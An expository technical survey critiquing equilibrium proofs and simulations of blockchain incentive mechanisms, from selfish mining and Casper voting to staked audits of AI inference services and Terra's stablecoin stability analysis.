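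An attacker with exactly a third of the power and γ = 0 only breaks even with Eyal and Sirer's strategy, while the best strategy earns 33.7% of the rewards. Part of the improvement comes from continuing to mine on a hidden branch after it falls behind. With 35% of the power, an attacker with one hidden block should abandon its branch only when the public branch reaches three blocks, rather than two.

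The search also exposed a weakness in Eyal and Sirer's proposed remedy, under which miners choose between tied branches at random. The threshold with this rule is 23.2% instead of the intended 25%. Because the choice is random, an attacker can force a tie with a block it finds after other miners have seen the rival block, so the attacker has more chances to catch up.

Sapirshtein and colleagues then ran their strategies in a simulator for ten million blocks and reported agreement to within one part in a million. Ordinary sampling error over that many blocks is more than a hundred times larger, so the reported precision is hard to explain, though the bounds don't depend on it.

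### Training an attacker

This method stops working when several miners are strategic, because an attacker can't see the others' hidden blocks, and the others may change their behaviour while the attacker adapts to them. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used deep reinforcement learning instead. A neural network takes the observed state of the chain as input and picks an action, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The designer has to write a simulator and choose the network's inputs and possible actions, but doesn't have to work out the probability of every transition.

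They first tried it on problems with known answers. With one attacker and γ = 0.5, the network learned to mine honestly when the attacker had less than 25% of the mining power, and above that it came within 1% of the optimal revenue. It also reproduced a known equilibrium between two mining pools that sabotage each other. These tests are encouraging, but a 1% error can hide a small gain from deviating. For example, an attacker with a third of the power and γ = 0 gains only about 1.1% over honest mining, even with the best strategy.

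Hou and colleagues then tested whether optimal selfish mining is an equilibrium when several miners use it. They simulated a network with honest miners, one miner using Sapirshtein and colleagues' strategy, and one trained miner with the same power as that rival. The trained miner earned more than it would have by copying its rival, so the strategy is optimal only against honest miners and is not an equilibrium. If the simulation had let the miner choose only between honest mining and optimal selfish mining, it would have found the opposite, because optimal selfish mining earned more than honest mining against this rival.

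### Who may react first

In the first version of this experiment, the trained miner had 20% of the mining power but earned slightly less than its fair share, and would have done so even if it had played the honest strategy. The cause was the "rushing adversary" assumption, a standard way to model the worst case in cryptography, under which attackers always see the honest party's move before choosing their own. A lone attacker can only benefit from the extra information, but when there are two, each also has to deal with a better-informed rival, and neither can act at the same moment as an honest miner would.

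Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vote. Players A, B and C each choose 0 or 1, and C's reward is the number of votes for the winning option. A votes at random. If B and C can both see A's vote, B can always vote the opposite way, and C gets 2 whichever way it votes. If neither can see A's vote, B has to guess, so all three agree a quarter of the time and C averages 2.25. C is therefore worse off when it can see A's vote, because B can see it too.

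In a version with changed timing, a new block appeared only every fourth turn. The honest party published on the turn after it found a block, and attackers had time to respond before the next one. An attacker could now imitate an honest miner exactly. The trained miner always earned more than its fair share and still beat optimal selfish mining. The refutation therefore still held, but the apparent penalty for being strategic disappeared.

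The new timing made training harder, because the network had to plan over more turns. Hou and colleagues trained for about two million episodes and for a while added a small reward for withholding blocks, to push the agents towards attacks. When three agents trained against each other, they settled on honest mining anyway. In one published run, where each had 17.3% of the mining power, one agent began to force more ties, immediately lost income, and went back to its earlier strategy.

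Hou and colleagues say this suggests, but doesn't prove, that honest mining is an equilibrium for three or more strategic miners. The result is also less surprising because each of the three has only 17.3% of the hash power. If two of them are honest, the third is a lone attacker, and its share is below Eyal and Sirer's threshold for profitable selfish mining, which is 28.6% when the tie-breaking share γ is 1/3, as in that run. It is more interesting that the agents didn't find a way for all three to profit at the expense of the remaining honest miners.

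*Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios* seems to contradict this. Its simulated attackers all use Eyal and Sirer's strategy, and with γ = 0.5 each needs 21% of the mining power to profit if there are two attackers, 19% if there are three, and 14% if there are five. But "profit" means earning more than one's share of the power, which isn't a deviation gain. Suppose three selfish miners have 20% each, which is above the threshold for three, so each earns a little over 20%. If one of them turns honest, the other two are below the threshold for two and earn less than 20% each. The honest side then collects more than its 60%, so the miner who switched also earns over 20%. That miner earns more than its share either way, and the published thresholds can't show which choice is better.

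### An attack outside the proof

Hou and colleagues used the same method to find a gap in a published equilibrium result. They studied a version of Casper that adds votes by depositors to a proof-of-work chain. Voters confirm a checkpoint block at regular intervals, and those who back the losing checkpoint lose part of their deposit. Buterin and colleagues had proved that honest voting is an equilibrium for voters with less than a third of the deposits. Hou and colleagues trained an agent that could both vote and mine in a simplified model of the protocol.

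The agent learned to hide two checkpoints of its own. When honest miners published a competing one, it released its first checkpoint to split the vote. It waited until almost a third of the votes had gone to the honest checkpoint, then released the second, which made its chain longer. The remaining voters followed the rules and switched to it, and the early voters paid the penalty. This raised the agent's relative voting reward by up to 30%.

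The proof was correct for voters whose only action is voting. Other proofs also restrict the actions they consider. Mueller-Frank and colleagues cite one for honest Bitcoin mining that holds up to 30.8% of the mining power but assumes each miner builds at most one block at each height, and another that assumes miners can't withhold blocks. More recent searches cover proof-of-stake. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (2025) describes work that used a similar learning method to approximate the best attacks by block proposers with different amounts of stake.

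### Empirical games

Testing one deviator requires a claimed equilibrium. Without one, researchers can estimate the payoffs for every combination of strategies from a chosen set, then look for equilibria in the resulting table. This method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis, and the table is called the empirical game. Wellman and colleagues list the ways it can differ from the real game: the simulator is itself a model, the chosen set usually covers only a small part of what agents could do, and the estimated payoffs contain sampling error.

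*Strategic Validator Liquidation in Proof-of-Stake Tokenomics*, by Zhao, Sas and Ventre, applies the method to validators deciding how much of their reward to sell. Their sales affect the token's price through feedback loops that are too complex to solve analytically. Selling lowers the price, which makes future rewards worth less. Validators who earn less take part less often, which makes the chain look less secure, so users leave and the price falls further.

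The simulation has 3,000 validators. Each first sells enough of its reward to cover its costs, then sells a fraction β of the rest. For 2,900 of them, β is always 0.5. The other 100 are strategic and choose from three intervals for β: Low (up to a third), Medium (a third to two-thirds) and High (above two-thirds). The program draws β at random from the chosen interval and keeps it for the whole run. A validator's payoff is its income from sales, minus costs, plus the change in the value of the tokens it holds.

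One hundred validators with three options each have $3^{100}$ combinations. Since the validators are interchangeable, only the number choosing each interval matters, which leaves

$$\binom{102}{2} = 5{,}151$$

combinations. Zhao and colleagues ran each of them 100 times, and repeated this for 81 regimes: a falling, flat or rising market, combined with 27 settings of the protocol's reward rules. That makes about 41.7 million simulations.

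They analysed each table with Alpha-Rank, an algorithm that models a population moving between combinations of strategies as those with higher payoffs replace those with lower ones. It treats this movement as a Markov chain and ranks the combinations by the share of time the chain spends in each. High selling ranked first in every falling and flat market, and Medium in every rising one, whatever the protocol settings.

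Alpha-Rank doesn't test for a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, it has the population spend a third of its time all playing rock, a third all playing paper and a third all playing scissors, even though a single player could gain by switching in each case. A high rank shows that a combination of strategies tends to persist under this kind of drift. Finding how much a validator could still gain by deviating takes a separate calculation, and Zhao and colleagues report the ranking but not this calculation.

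### What "equilibrium" means with three intervals

That calculation would need more runs. The payoff of one Medium seller among 99 High sellers is estimated from a single validator in each of 100 runs. The table has 15,150 payoffs, and with 100 runs each, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that every estimate is off by at most 26% of the payoff range. The real errors are surely much smaller, but small differences between strategies would need separate confirmation.

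The menu itself is a bigger limitation. "High" means a random draw between two-thirds and one, so the result can't show whether a validator should sell 70% or everything. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as regions. Validators also can't change β during a run, so the simulation can't test the obvious strategy of selling more when the price is high.

The strategic validators also have little influence on the market they adapt to. If all 100 switch to High, the average β across the 3,000 validators rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. So the table comes close to showing what one validator should do when nearly everybody else sells half. Strategic selling can't have contributed much to the price drop of about 60% in the falling market. If all 3,000 validators sold at the High rate, the average β would be 0.83, and the price, the participation and perhaps the best strategy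 could be quite different.

Surprisingly, Low didn't win in rising markets. The median price there rose by 127%, so a validator that held on to its reward should have done better than one that sold half of it early. The likely reason is a participation rule that validators don't choose. In each period, a validator takes part with a probability that depends on its recent income, and only tokens sold count as income. A validator that sells just enough to cover its costs has a net income of about zero, so it takes part only half the time and misses rewards.

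A validator that held its tokens and always took part might therefore beat Medium, but the simulation didn't include this strategy. Training one validator against the top-ranked population, with free choice over both selling and participation, would test this. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) surveys methods that automate this step. They solve a game with a small set of strategies, find the most profitable deviation from the solution (a best response), add it to the set and solve again.

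### A proof that covers every deviation

In *Reserve Depletion and Security Runway in Proof-of-Stake Systems*, Penna and Schneider (2026) also study validators whose income depends on a token's price, but they can rule out every deviation with algebra. They consider a chain that pays validators from user fees and a finite token reserve, and ask how large the reserve must be to keep the chain secure until fees alone can pay the validators.

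Each of $N$ validators chooses how much secure capacity $a_i$ to supply, with total $s$. Users pay a fee of $F - bs$ per unit, so more capacity means lower fees. The protocol diverts a share θ of the fees to the reserve $R$ and pays out a fraction ρ of the reserve each period, at token price $P$. With operating costs of $\frac{\kappa}{2}a_i^2$, validator $i$ earns

$$u_i = (1-\theta)(F-bs)\,a_i + \rho P R\,\frac{a_i}{s} - \frac{\kappa}{2}a_i^2$$

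If the others supply anything at all, this payoff is a curve in $a_i$ that bends downwards everywhere. It has a single peak, and a validator at the peak can't gain from any other amount, large or small. Setting the slope to zero with all validators alike gives

$$(1-\theta)F - A s + \frac{B P R}{s} = 0, \qquad A = \frac{\kappa}{N} + \frac{N+1}{N}(1-\theta)b, \qquad B = \frac{N-1}{N}\rho$$

unless the fee would fall below zero, in which case supply stops at $F/b$. Solving for $R$ gives the smallest reserve that supports a required level of security. With Penna and Schneider's illustrative values ($N = 5$, θ = 0.25, ρ = 0.04, κ = 0.6, $b = 0.8$) and a required $s$ of 1, $A$ is 0.84 and $B$ is 0.032. If $F = 1$, the reserve has to hold 2.81 tokens at a price of 1, and 5.63 tokens if the price halves. Once $F$ reaches 1.12, fees are enough and the chain needs no reserve.

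At a price of 1 with the minimum reserve, each validator supplies 0.2 and earns 0.0405. Supplying the maximum of 0.25 would earn it 0.0380. If a researcher divided the allowed range into three intervals, as Zhao and colleagues did for selling, the equilibrium of that smaller game would be the top interval, from 0.167 to 0.25, which contains the correct supply of 0.2. But five validators in that interval could supply from 0.83 to 1.25 in total, so the result wouldn't show whether the chain reaches its required security of 1.

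Penna and Schneider get this precision by simplifying their model. The token price moves at random and doesn't respond to what validators do, so the selling pressure that Zhao and colleagues set out to study can't arise. The validators are identical, and the formula covers only equilibria in which they all act alike. The validators also consider only the current period, even though its fees refill the reserve that pays them later.

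When validators look ahead, the closed formula no longer applies. Penna and Schneider prove that an equilibrium still exists for a finite number of periods and a finite set of states. They also show that, if a larger reserve is worth something to validators, those who look ahead supply more than short-sighted validators would whenever $F - \frac{N+1}{N}bs$ is positive. In the example it is 0.04, so the effect is positive but weak. A simulation could start from the exact short-sighted solution, relax short-sightedness, the assumption its proof depends on most, for one validator, and measure how much that validator gains while the others follow the formula.

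## How are proofs about staked audits of AI services checked?

Some services sell answers from AI models that run on strangers' computers. A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the operator ran it or substituted a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs would show which model ran, but they take orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. Many designs therefore require each operator to post a stake and re-run a random sample of the answers. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports that its checks take about 1% as much computation as the original work.

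*EigenAI* (2026) describes two kinds of check. In a light audit, a few random nodes re-run an answer but cannot slash the operator's stake. In a full challenge, a committee re-runs the answer, and the operator loses its stake if two-thirds of the committee find a difference of even one byte. *EigenAI* counts both checks towards the risk that deters cheating, although a cheating operator loses nothing from a light audit unless somebody follows it with a challenge.

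Papers on staked audits of AI services often prove that honesty is best in a single round and then simulate many rounds. The simulations differ a good deal in how freely agents can change their behaviour.

### Audits that make mistakes

An honest operator can fail an audit. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and this order can depend on how busy the server is (*DiFR*, 2025). Even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it on different hardware (*Hawkeye*, 2026). Using the same hardware and software removes much of the variation. Where operators' equipment differs, *DiFR* predicts that auditors will still need statistical tests, which can wrongly flag honest operators and miss cheating.

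The worker in the audit game saves $c = 1$ by faking a job, faces an audit with probability $p = 0.05$ and has $S = 30$ at stake. Suppose audits miss a share $m$ of fakes and wrongly fail a share $f$ of honest jobs. Faking then costs $p(1-m)S$ in expected penalties and honesty costs $pfS$, so honesty pays if

$$pS(1-m-f) \ge c$$

If audits catch every fake but wrongly fail one honest job in ten, a worker expects to lose 1.35 more per job in penalties by faking than by working honestly, down from 1.5 with error-free audits. Honest work is still more profitable by 0.35 per job. If audits also miss one fake in ten, the extra loss from faking falls to 1.2. In both cases, an honest worker loses an average of 0.15 per job to wrongful penalties, which the fee has to cover.

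The false alarms also shrink the safety margin. They raise the break-even stake from 20 to 22.2, so faking becomes profitable after a 26% fall in the token's price instead of a fall of more than a third. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) calls a system "robustly secure" if it has a large enough buffer to survive a sudden loss of stake, for example when a software error gets validators slashed.

Slashing itself can use up the buffer. Suppose the worker deposits 60 and each failed audit takes half of whatever is left. The first penalty is 30, as before, but the second is only 15. A short program can follow these changes:

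```
deposit = 60;  price = 1;  income = 0
repeat for each job:
    price = price × random_change()
    penalty = price × deposit / 2
    fake = choose(penalty)
    if fake:                        income += 1
    if random() < 0.05:             # an audit takes place
        if fake or random() < 0.10: # the worker fails it
            income -= penalty
            deposit = deposit / 2
```

An honest worker fails one job in 200 on average, so after 200 jobs 63% of honest workers have lost half their deposit at least once. If they haven't topped it up and the price hasn't moved, they would now earn 0.325 more per job by faking. The simulation shows this only if the function `choose` compares the two payoffs. Much of the population then turns to cheating, even though honesty was optimal for every worker at the start. If `choose` instead always returns "honest" for a worker labelled honest,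 that worker stays honest even after losing the deposit money.

The last two lines of the program always execute, and a proof that subtracts the penalty likewise assumes that the penalty is always collected. *Too Late to Slash* points out that automatic slashing depends on the consensus process, which attackers may control, whereas courts enforce claims on ordinary collateral.

### Auditors with fixed habits

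*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng et al., 2026) applies staking to the auditors themselves. Its system, SIGIL, is a registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load. At least five staked auditors vote on whether a new skill is safe. Those who vote with the consensus earn a reward, and the others lose twice the base reward.

The proof covers one round in which one auditor is strategic and the other 19 vote truthfully. A truthful vote earns the reward and a false one incurs the penalty. Shen and colleagues conclude that honest auditing is the unique Nash equilibrium, but this is true only while the others are truthful. If all the others approve everything, the last auditor also does best to approve, because the payment follows the consensus. The approvers would lose something only if somebody later proved that a skill was malicious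 and a new audit reversed the verdict.

The proof handles bribes by assuming that a rational briber offers less than the penalty. With a reward of 0.56 credits and a penalty of 1.12, an auditor would need a bribe of more than 1.68 credits to lie. Three votes out of five would cost a little over 5 credits, which may be much less than a password-stealing skill is worth. If three auditors of equal reputation sell their votes, they form the consensus, so they collect the reward and the two honest auditors pay the penalty.

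The simulation has 20 auditors, 15 honest and 5 malicious, and draws 5 of them in each of 600 rounds. Everybody starts with 100 credits. Shen and colleagues compare four types, each with its own fixed rate of correct votes. An average auditor votes 150 times, and one who is right with probability $q$ gains $1.68q - 1.12$ credits per vote, so the final balances are easy to predict:

| Type | Correct votes | Predicted balance | Simulated balance |
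|---|---|---|---|
| Fully honest | 100% | 184 | 189 |
| Mostly honest | 80% | 134 | 148 |
| Stealthy malicious | 50% | 58 | 35 |
| Default malicious | 30% | 8 | 0 |

The differences are at most about two standard deviations for a single auditor. Auditors who are right more than two-thirds of the time gain money and those below that rate lose it, so the order of the four types was certain before the run began.

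The run also departs from SIGIL's rules in two ways. First, it pays for correct votes, while the protocol pays for agreeing with the consensus. Under the protocol's rule, a malicious majority could get an honest voter slashed, and 7% of randomly drawn committees have such a majority at the outset. Second, the run pays everyone the full reward, while the protocol scales the reward by reputation and starts newcomers at a tenth of the maximum. At that rate, a newcomer would have to be right 95% of the time to break even. The mostly honest auditors prosper in the simulation, but they finish with only 327 reputation points out of 1,000, and even at that level they would lose about 0.08 credits per vote under the protocol's rule.

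Each auditor in the run follows a fixed habit, so the run tests which habits are profitable, not whether an auditor who could choose would stay honest. Such an auditor might vote truthfully until it had a high reputation and then sell one vote, losing 30 reputation points that two correct votes would restore. A proper search for a profitable deviation would let one auditor choose how to vote while the rest keep their habits.

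An even simpler deviation is to vote without looking. SIGIL's game can't represent this because auditing costs nothing in that game. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem in *TRUST*, where staked auditors check the reasoning steps of AI models. The paper proves that, with suitable settings, honest auditors almost surely profit and malicious ones almost surely lose, and its simulated profit curves for honest, guessing and malicious auditors agree with the proof. But it also notes that 70–85% of reasoning steps are correct, so an auditor who approves everything without looking is usually right.

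In the paper's own example, an auditor who approves everything without doing any work earns at least as much as an honest one. An honest human auditor errs 30% of the time, earns 6 for each correct vote, and loses 8 for half of the wrong ones, for an average of 3.0 per step. The same calculation gives between 3.0 and 4.5 for an auditor who approves everything. Neither the theorem nor the curves include this kind of auditor. Huang and colleagues suggest planting steps with known errors to expose it.

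### Agents who learn from their own audits

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, let their simulated agents adapt. AME divides the revenue from AI-generated images among the people whose data, models and prompts went into them, and the computers that do the work post stakes. A caught cheat loses its fee $R$ as well as a fraction γ of its stake. Leaving reputation aside, honesty pays if

$$p(R+\gamma S) \ge c$$

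In a typical case, a job costs 60% of the fee $R$ and cheating avoids 80% of that cost, so cheating saves $c = 0.48R$. With a 10% audit rate and full slashing, the stake must be at least 3.8 times the fee to deter cheating. A cheat who is caught also loses reputation and, by assumption, future income, which lowers the required stake.

Shi and colleagues recommend a stake equal to seven fees. They drew costs and savings at random and found that this stake was enough in more than 99.9% of cases. When they lowered the effective audit rate from 10% to about 8% in another calculation, it was enough in only about 96%.

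The learning simulation has 100 agents and 500 rounds. Each agent estimates what honesty earns and what cheating earns, with both estimates starting at 50. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate and occasionally picks at random. It then moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. This is a simple form of Q-learning, and the estimates are called Q-values.

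At the end, 1.2% of actions were honest with no audits or penalties, compared with 98.8% with every job audited and full slashing. These are the most extreme results the program allows, because by round 500 an agent still acts at random 2.4% of the time, and half of those random actions are honest. Every agent in a given run had therefore reached the same preference. Both results were largely predictable from the settings.

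With 10% audits and a stake, honesty reached 89.1%, and adding reputation raised it to 95.7%. Some of the remaining cheating probably comes from the agents' short memories. At the recommended stake of seven fees, one slash pushes an agent's estimate for cheating well below its estimate for honesty. Five experimental cheats in a row can bring it back above if none are audited, which has a 59% chance of happening. The agent then cheats until an audit catches it, although cheating earns less on average. A slower learning rate would change the honesty figure even if the incentives stayed the same.

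The effect of starting both estimates at 50 depends on the fee, but Shi and colleagues don't give the fee or the stake for this run. If the fee is 1, both estimates start far too high, and each action needs about 37 tries before its estimate is within one fee of the true value. Agents would then behave honestly about half the time for the first 75 rounds, whatever the incentives. If the fee is 100, an honest job earns 40 and an undetected fake earns 88. The first honest job would then lower an agent's estimate for honesty, and the agent would cheat until an audit caught it.

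Other research shows that starting values can matter a great deal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do best jointly by cooperating, but each gains in the short run by defecting. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports that pessimistic starting values lowered cooperation among Q-learners at every setting it considered. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that learners can move from constant defection to cooperation if their starting values are "optimistic enough". The learners in both papers respond to each other. AME's agents apparently don't, since each one's payoff depends on its own actions and audits, so the 100 agents are closer to 100 repetitions of a one-agent problem. The effect of their starting values may well have worn off by round 500. Running the simulation again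 with low starting values would show whether it had, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) makes a similar comparison for its own Q-learners.

AME's agents are adaptive in a narrow sense. They choose between two actions and keep no record of their stake or reputation, so they can't learn to build a good reputation and then exploit it.

### One stake, many rounds

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study operators who plan ahead. Restaking lets ether that already secures Ethereum also guarantee other services, such as running AI models. The penalty, called slashing, usually takes a fraction α of the operator's current stake, so each penalty makes the next one smaller, while the savings from faking an answer stay the same.

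If an operator fakes every round, its expected stake after $t$ rounds is $S(1-p\alpha)^t$. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round, which mostly reflects the chance that it will still be in business. With perfect audits, the total gain from always faking is

$$\frac{c}{1-\delta} - \frac{p\alpha S}{1-\delta(1-p\alpha)}$$

and this is zero or less only if

$$p\alpha S \ge c\left(1+\frac{\delta p\alpha}{1-\delta}\right)$$

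The one-round condition is the same without the bracket. For the worker with a deposit of 60, $p\alpha S$ is 1.5. The repeated game requires at least 1.475 if δ = 0.95, so the deposit is just large enough. If δ = 0.98, it requires at least 2.225, and always faking is profitable. A more patient worker (higher δ) is less honest because it will accept early losses to reach the stage when it has little deposit left to lose.

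The inequality is correct, but Shang and colleagues apply it less convincingly. They conclude that three published designs, including EigenAI and VeriLLM, pass the one-round test but fail the repeated one, with gains from cheating of 1.5–8%. This conclusion assumes that operators stake only the one-round minimum. With a 1% audit rate, 20% slashing and a saving from cheating of a quarter of the fee, that minimum is 125 fees, and the repeated game raises it to 130 at δ = 0.95. Shang and colleagues put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 fees, well above both minimums.

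The published values of δ are also inconsistent. The cited exit rates and capital costs imply 0.985–0.995, not 0.92–0.98. At 0.995, the required stake is 175 fees, still far below 1,000. The reported gains also look too large. For the settings above, the formula gives 0.9%, while the published range for EigenAI is 5.4–8.2%. Inserting a stake of roughly 1,000 fees into a formula that holds only for a stake of 125 gives gains of that size.

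Shang and colleagues then propose a mechanism that audits suspicious operators more often, slashes them harder, and keeps a departing operator's stake at risk for 200 rounds. They prove that it deters operators who cheat at a constant rate if δ is above a threshold. The suspicion score needs some outside evidence, so they used nine pairs of real models to measure how it responds to cheating. It responded more strongly than they had assumed.

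The simulation covers more kinds of cheating than the theorem. Some operators cheat periodically, some cheat and then leave, and some go on cheating while they withdraw their stake. One learns by trial and error which behaviour pays. It uses two calibrations. The "stress" one audits 20% of rounds and deliberately weakens the new mechanism's first penalties to 10% of the stake. The "deployment" one raises them to 20%, as in EigenAI, but still audits 20% of rounds, which is twenty times the rate they attribute to EigenAI. The table gives the gain over honest operation, with δ = 0.95:

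| Operator's strategy | Fixed 50% slashing | New mechanism, stress | New mechanism, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats half the time | +4.2% | +5.1% | not reported |
| Cheats at the best constant rate | +9.4% | +6.2% | +2.9% |
| Learns by trial and error | +6.4% | +4.6% | not reported |
| Cheats, then leaves | +11.8% | +9.3% | −1.2% |

The second row conflicts with the theorem. Shang and colleagues calculate a threshold of 0.932 for the stress calibration, so at δ = 0.95 no constant rate of cheating should be profitable. They attribute the conflict to the weakened first penalties, but a more basic problem is that the proof assumes penalties never reduce the stake, the same mistake they found in the one-round analysis.

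An operator can lose its deposit only once. In the stress calibration, the deposit is about 3.1 fees, and always cheating saves 0.25 fees per round, worth 5 fees in total at δ = 0.95. Even an operator that lost its whole deposit in the first round would come out ahead, unless the protocol also expelled it and cost it future fees. With heavy auditing, the necessary deposit under the theorem is as low as 0.23 fees, less than an operator saves with a single fake answer. The simulation correctly produced a different result from the theorem because it let the stake shrink.

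Full slashing avoids the problem because a caught operator loses its whole stake and its future business. In the simulation, it turned the gains from cheating into losses of 84–87%. Shang and colleagues reject it because a single false alarm would ruin an honest operator, but their baseline model assumes perfect audits and they don't quantify the damage. For example, with a stake of 1,000 fees, 1% audits and a 10% false-alarm rate, an honest operator would lose an average of one fee per round, which is everything it earns, compared with a fifth of a fee under 20% slashing.

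### A proof that nobody has simulated yet

*Rationally Analyzing SHELBY* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) offers a proof but no simulation. Goren works for Aptos Labs, one of the two companies behind Shelby. Shelby stores files instead of running models, but it also needs a way to audit its auditors. Storage providers audit each other off-chain and report a pass or a fail. The blockchain then selects a few of the reported passes at random and requires the evidence for them.

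Without that second check, the only equilibrium in pure strategies is for everybody to store nothing, audit nothing and report that everyone passed. With it, honesty is the unique equilibrium if storage pays more than it costs and two further conditions hold. Write $r$ for the reward for reporting a pass, $k$ for the cost of an audit, $q$ for the chance of an inspection, $t$ for the penalty, and ε for the rate at which honest providers submit faulty proofs by accident. Then the proof needs

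$$r \ge \frac{k}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \ge \frac{1-q}{q}\,r + \frac{k}{\varepsilon q}$$

Because ε is in the last denominator, the equilibrium proof holds only if some of the audited proofs are faulty by accident. An auditor who reports passes without looking is caught only when a proof is faulty. Crystal and colleagues estimate $k$ at \$0.0000001, $r$ at five times that, $q$ at 1 in 5,000 and $t$ at \$1,000 or more. With a \$1,000 penalty, the condition holds as long as at least one proof in two million is faulty, which seems a safe assumption.

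A more worrying assumption is that an honest auditor never fails an inspection. The blockchain slashes auditors who can't produce the evidence in time, which could easily happen because of a disk failure or an outage. An audit earns a profit of \$0.0000004, while an auditor who is certain to fail inspection has an expected loss of \$0.20 per audit. If honest auditors fail more than one inspection in 500,000, they lose money by auditing and would do better to report that everybody failed, which costs nothing in the model. If half of the auditors did this, providers who had stored their files properly would lose their storage rewards.

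A simulation could test how likely this is by giving auditors occasional outages, some hitting many auditors at once, and letting each auditor switch to reporting failures when that pays better. It could also run for many rounds, whereas Crystal and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static. Their results on collusion cover groups of fewer than half the providers and count each provider as a separate player. Simulating a company with many provider accounts would show how much it could gain by having them pass each other's audits without checking, and how much extra stake it would take to stop the company from controlling a majority.

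## Which parameter choices can decide the answer in advance?

In 2019 Nicholas Platias and Marco Di Maggio tested the stability of TerraUSD (UST), a stablecoin, which is a token whose issuer aims to keep its price fixed, in this case at one dollar. UST collapsed in May 2022. Yip's memorandum for the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, *An Event Study on the May 2022 Stablecoin Market Crash* (2022), records that the 2019 test drew its scenarios from geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of random prices. That model almost never produces a fall as fast as the one in May 2022.

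UST was not backed by dollars. Anyone could swap one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, a second token with a floating price. If UST traded at 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it, sell the LUNA for a dollar and keep two cents. Such trades removed UST from circulation and pushed its price back up, but only while somebody was willing to buy the LUNA.

### Prices that ignore their holders

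Under geometric Brownian motion, a price that starts at $X_0$ is, after $t$ years,

$$X_t = X_0\exp\left(\left(\mu-\tfrac12\sigma^2\right)t+\sigma W_t\right)$$

Here μ is the drift, σ is the annual volatility, and $W_t$ is a normally distributed random number with variance $t$. A volatility of σ = 1, or 100% a year, is common for crypto-assets, according to *An Analysis of the Stability Characteristics of Celo*, a study of a rival stablecoin by cLabs, one of its development teams. At that volatility, the logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/365} = 0.117$ over five days. A 99% fall changes the logarithm by −4.6, which is 39 standard deviations. The chance of this is less than one in $10^{300}$, so no feasible number of runs would include such a fall.

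*How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) describes LUNA's fall from $80 to almost nothing within days. A modeller would have to set annual volatility above 1,000% to make a 99% fall in five days as likely as a three-standard-deviation event.

Over longer periods, drift matters more than volatility. cLabs plotted 30 years of simulated prices at 75% volatility for three values of μ. The formula gives these results for a price that starts at 1:

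| Annual drift μ | Median price after 30 years | Paths that end below the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 98% |
| 0.28 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 710 | 6% |

With zero drift, the average price stays at 1 because a few paths with very large gains offset the many that lose nearly everything. Under the same stablecoin rules, a reserve of such assets would look hopeless in the first row and excellent in the last.

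Price data can't easily show which row is right. The standard error of an estimated drift is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ years, however often the modeller samples the price. At 75% volatility, telling a drift of 0 from one of 0.5 at two standard errors takes nine years of data, which few crypto-assets have, and telling 0 from 0.28 takes about 28 years.

cLabs didn't try to forecast. For its main simulation it chose the drift that leaves half of all paths above the start and half below. It also switched to a process that pulls prices back towards a long-run level, but set the pull so low that half of a deviation would take nearly 700 years to disappear. Over 30 years, this is almost the same as the middle row of the table.

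cLabs then added sudden jumps, about five a year for each asset and for demand, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm. These make the extremes more common, but a single jump would have to be 15 standard deviations to take away 99% of the value. Adding jumps to a model doesn't put a Terra-sized crash within its reach unless the jumps are large enough.

An exact formula has the same weakness as a simulation if it uses the same price process. *DeFi Liquidation Risk Modeling Using Geometric Brownian Motion* (Belenko and Vosorov, 2025) gives a formula for the probability that a loan's collateral falls to the level at which the lending system sells it. The formula replaces a slow simulation, but it still assumes geometric Brownian motion with zero drift.

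The formula can expose a poor choice of time step. Suppose that the system sells the collateral if its price falls by a third, and that volatility is 100%. The price has a 0.42% chance of touching that level at some point in a week. A simulation with weekly steps would check only the price at the end of the week, which is below that level in 0.21% of cases. It would miss half of the forced sales, because in those cases the price recovers before the week ends.

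### What Terra's developers assumed

Terra's developers also published an early stability analysis that needed no simulation. They treated LUNA as a reserve and valued it by the transaction fees that its holders would earn. If $T$ is the value of stablecoins in circulation, $V$ the number of times each one changes hands in a year, $f$ the fee per transaction and $m$ the multiple of annual fees that investors will pay, the reserve is worth

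$$R = f\,T\,V\,m$$

They required $R \ge T$, or $fVm \ge 1$, for the worst case, in which nearly every user leaves. They took $V = 10$, a historical average for the dollar, and $m = 5$, the multiple at which American Express traded at the bottom of the 2008 crisis. With these values, a fee of 2% is enough, and they concluded that the system would stay solvent in "the most extreme conditions".

The values of $V$ and $m$ sound cautious, but the formula calculates LUNA's fee income as if nobody had left. If a fraction $d$ of demand disappears for good, only $1-d$ of the transactions remain to pay fees. The condition becomes

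$$f(1-d)\,T\,V\,m \ge d\,T \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad fVm \ge \frac{d}{1-d}$$

With a fee of 2%, the reserve covers a fall in demand of up to 50%. Covering a 99% fall would require a fee of 198% of every transaction. The fault was in the equation, so no cautious choice of $V$ or $m$ could have fixed it, and a sensitivity analysis of the original formula wouldn't have found it.

The same document describes a plan to phase out a reserve of ordinary money as the system grows. It models the users as e-commerce companies, each with a fixed probability of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. By the fifth year, with about 140 large companies that each have a 5% chance of leaving, the expected maximum fall in demand is 11%.

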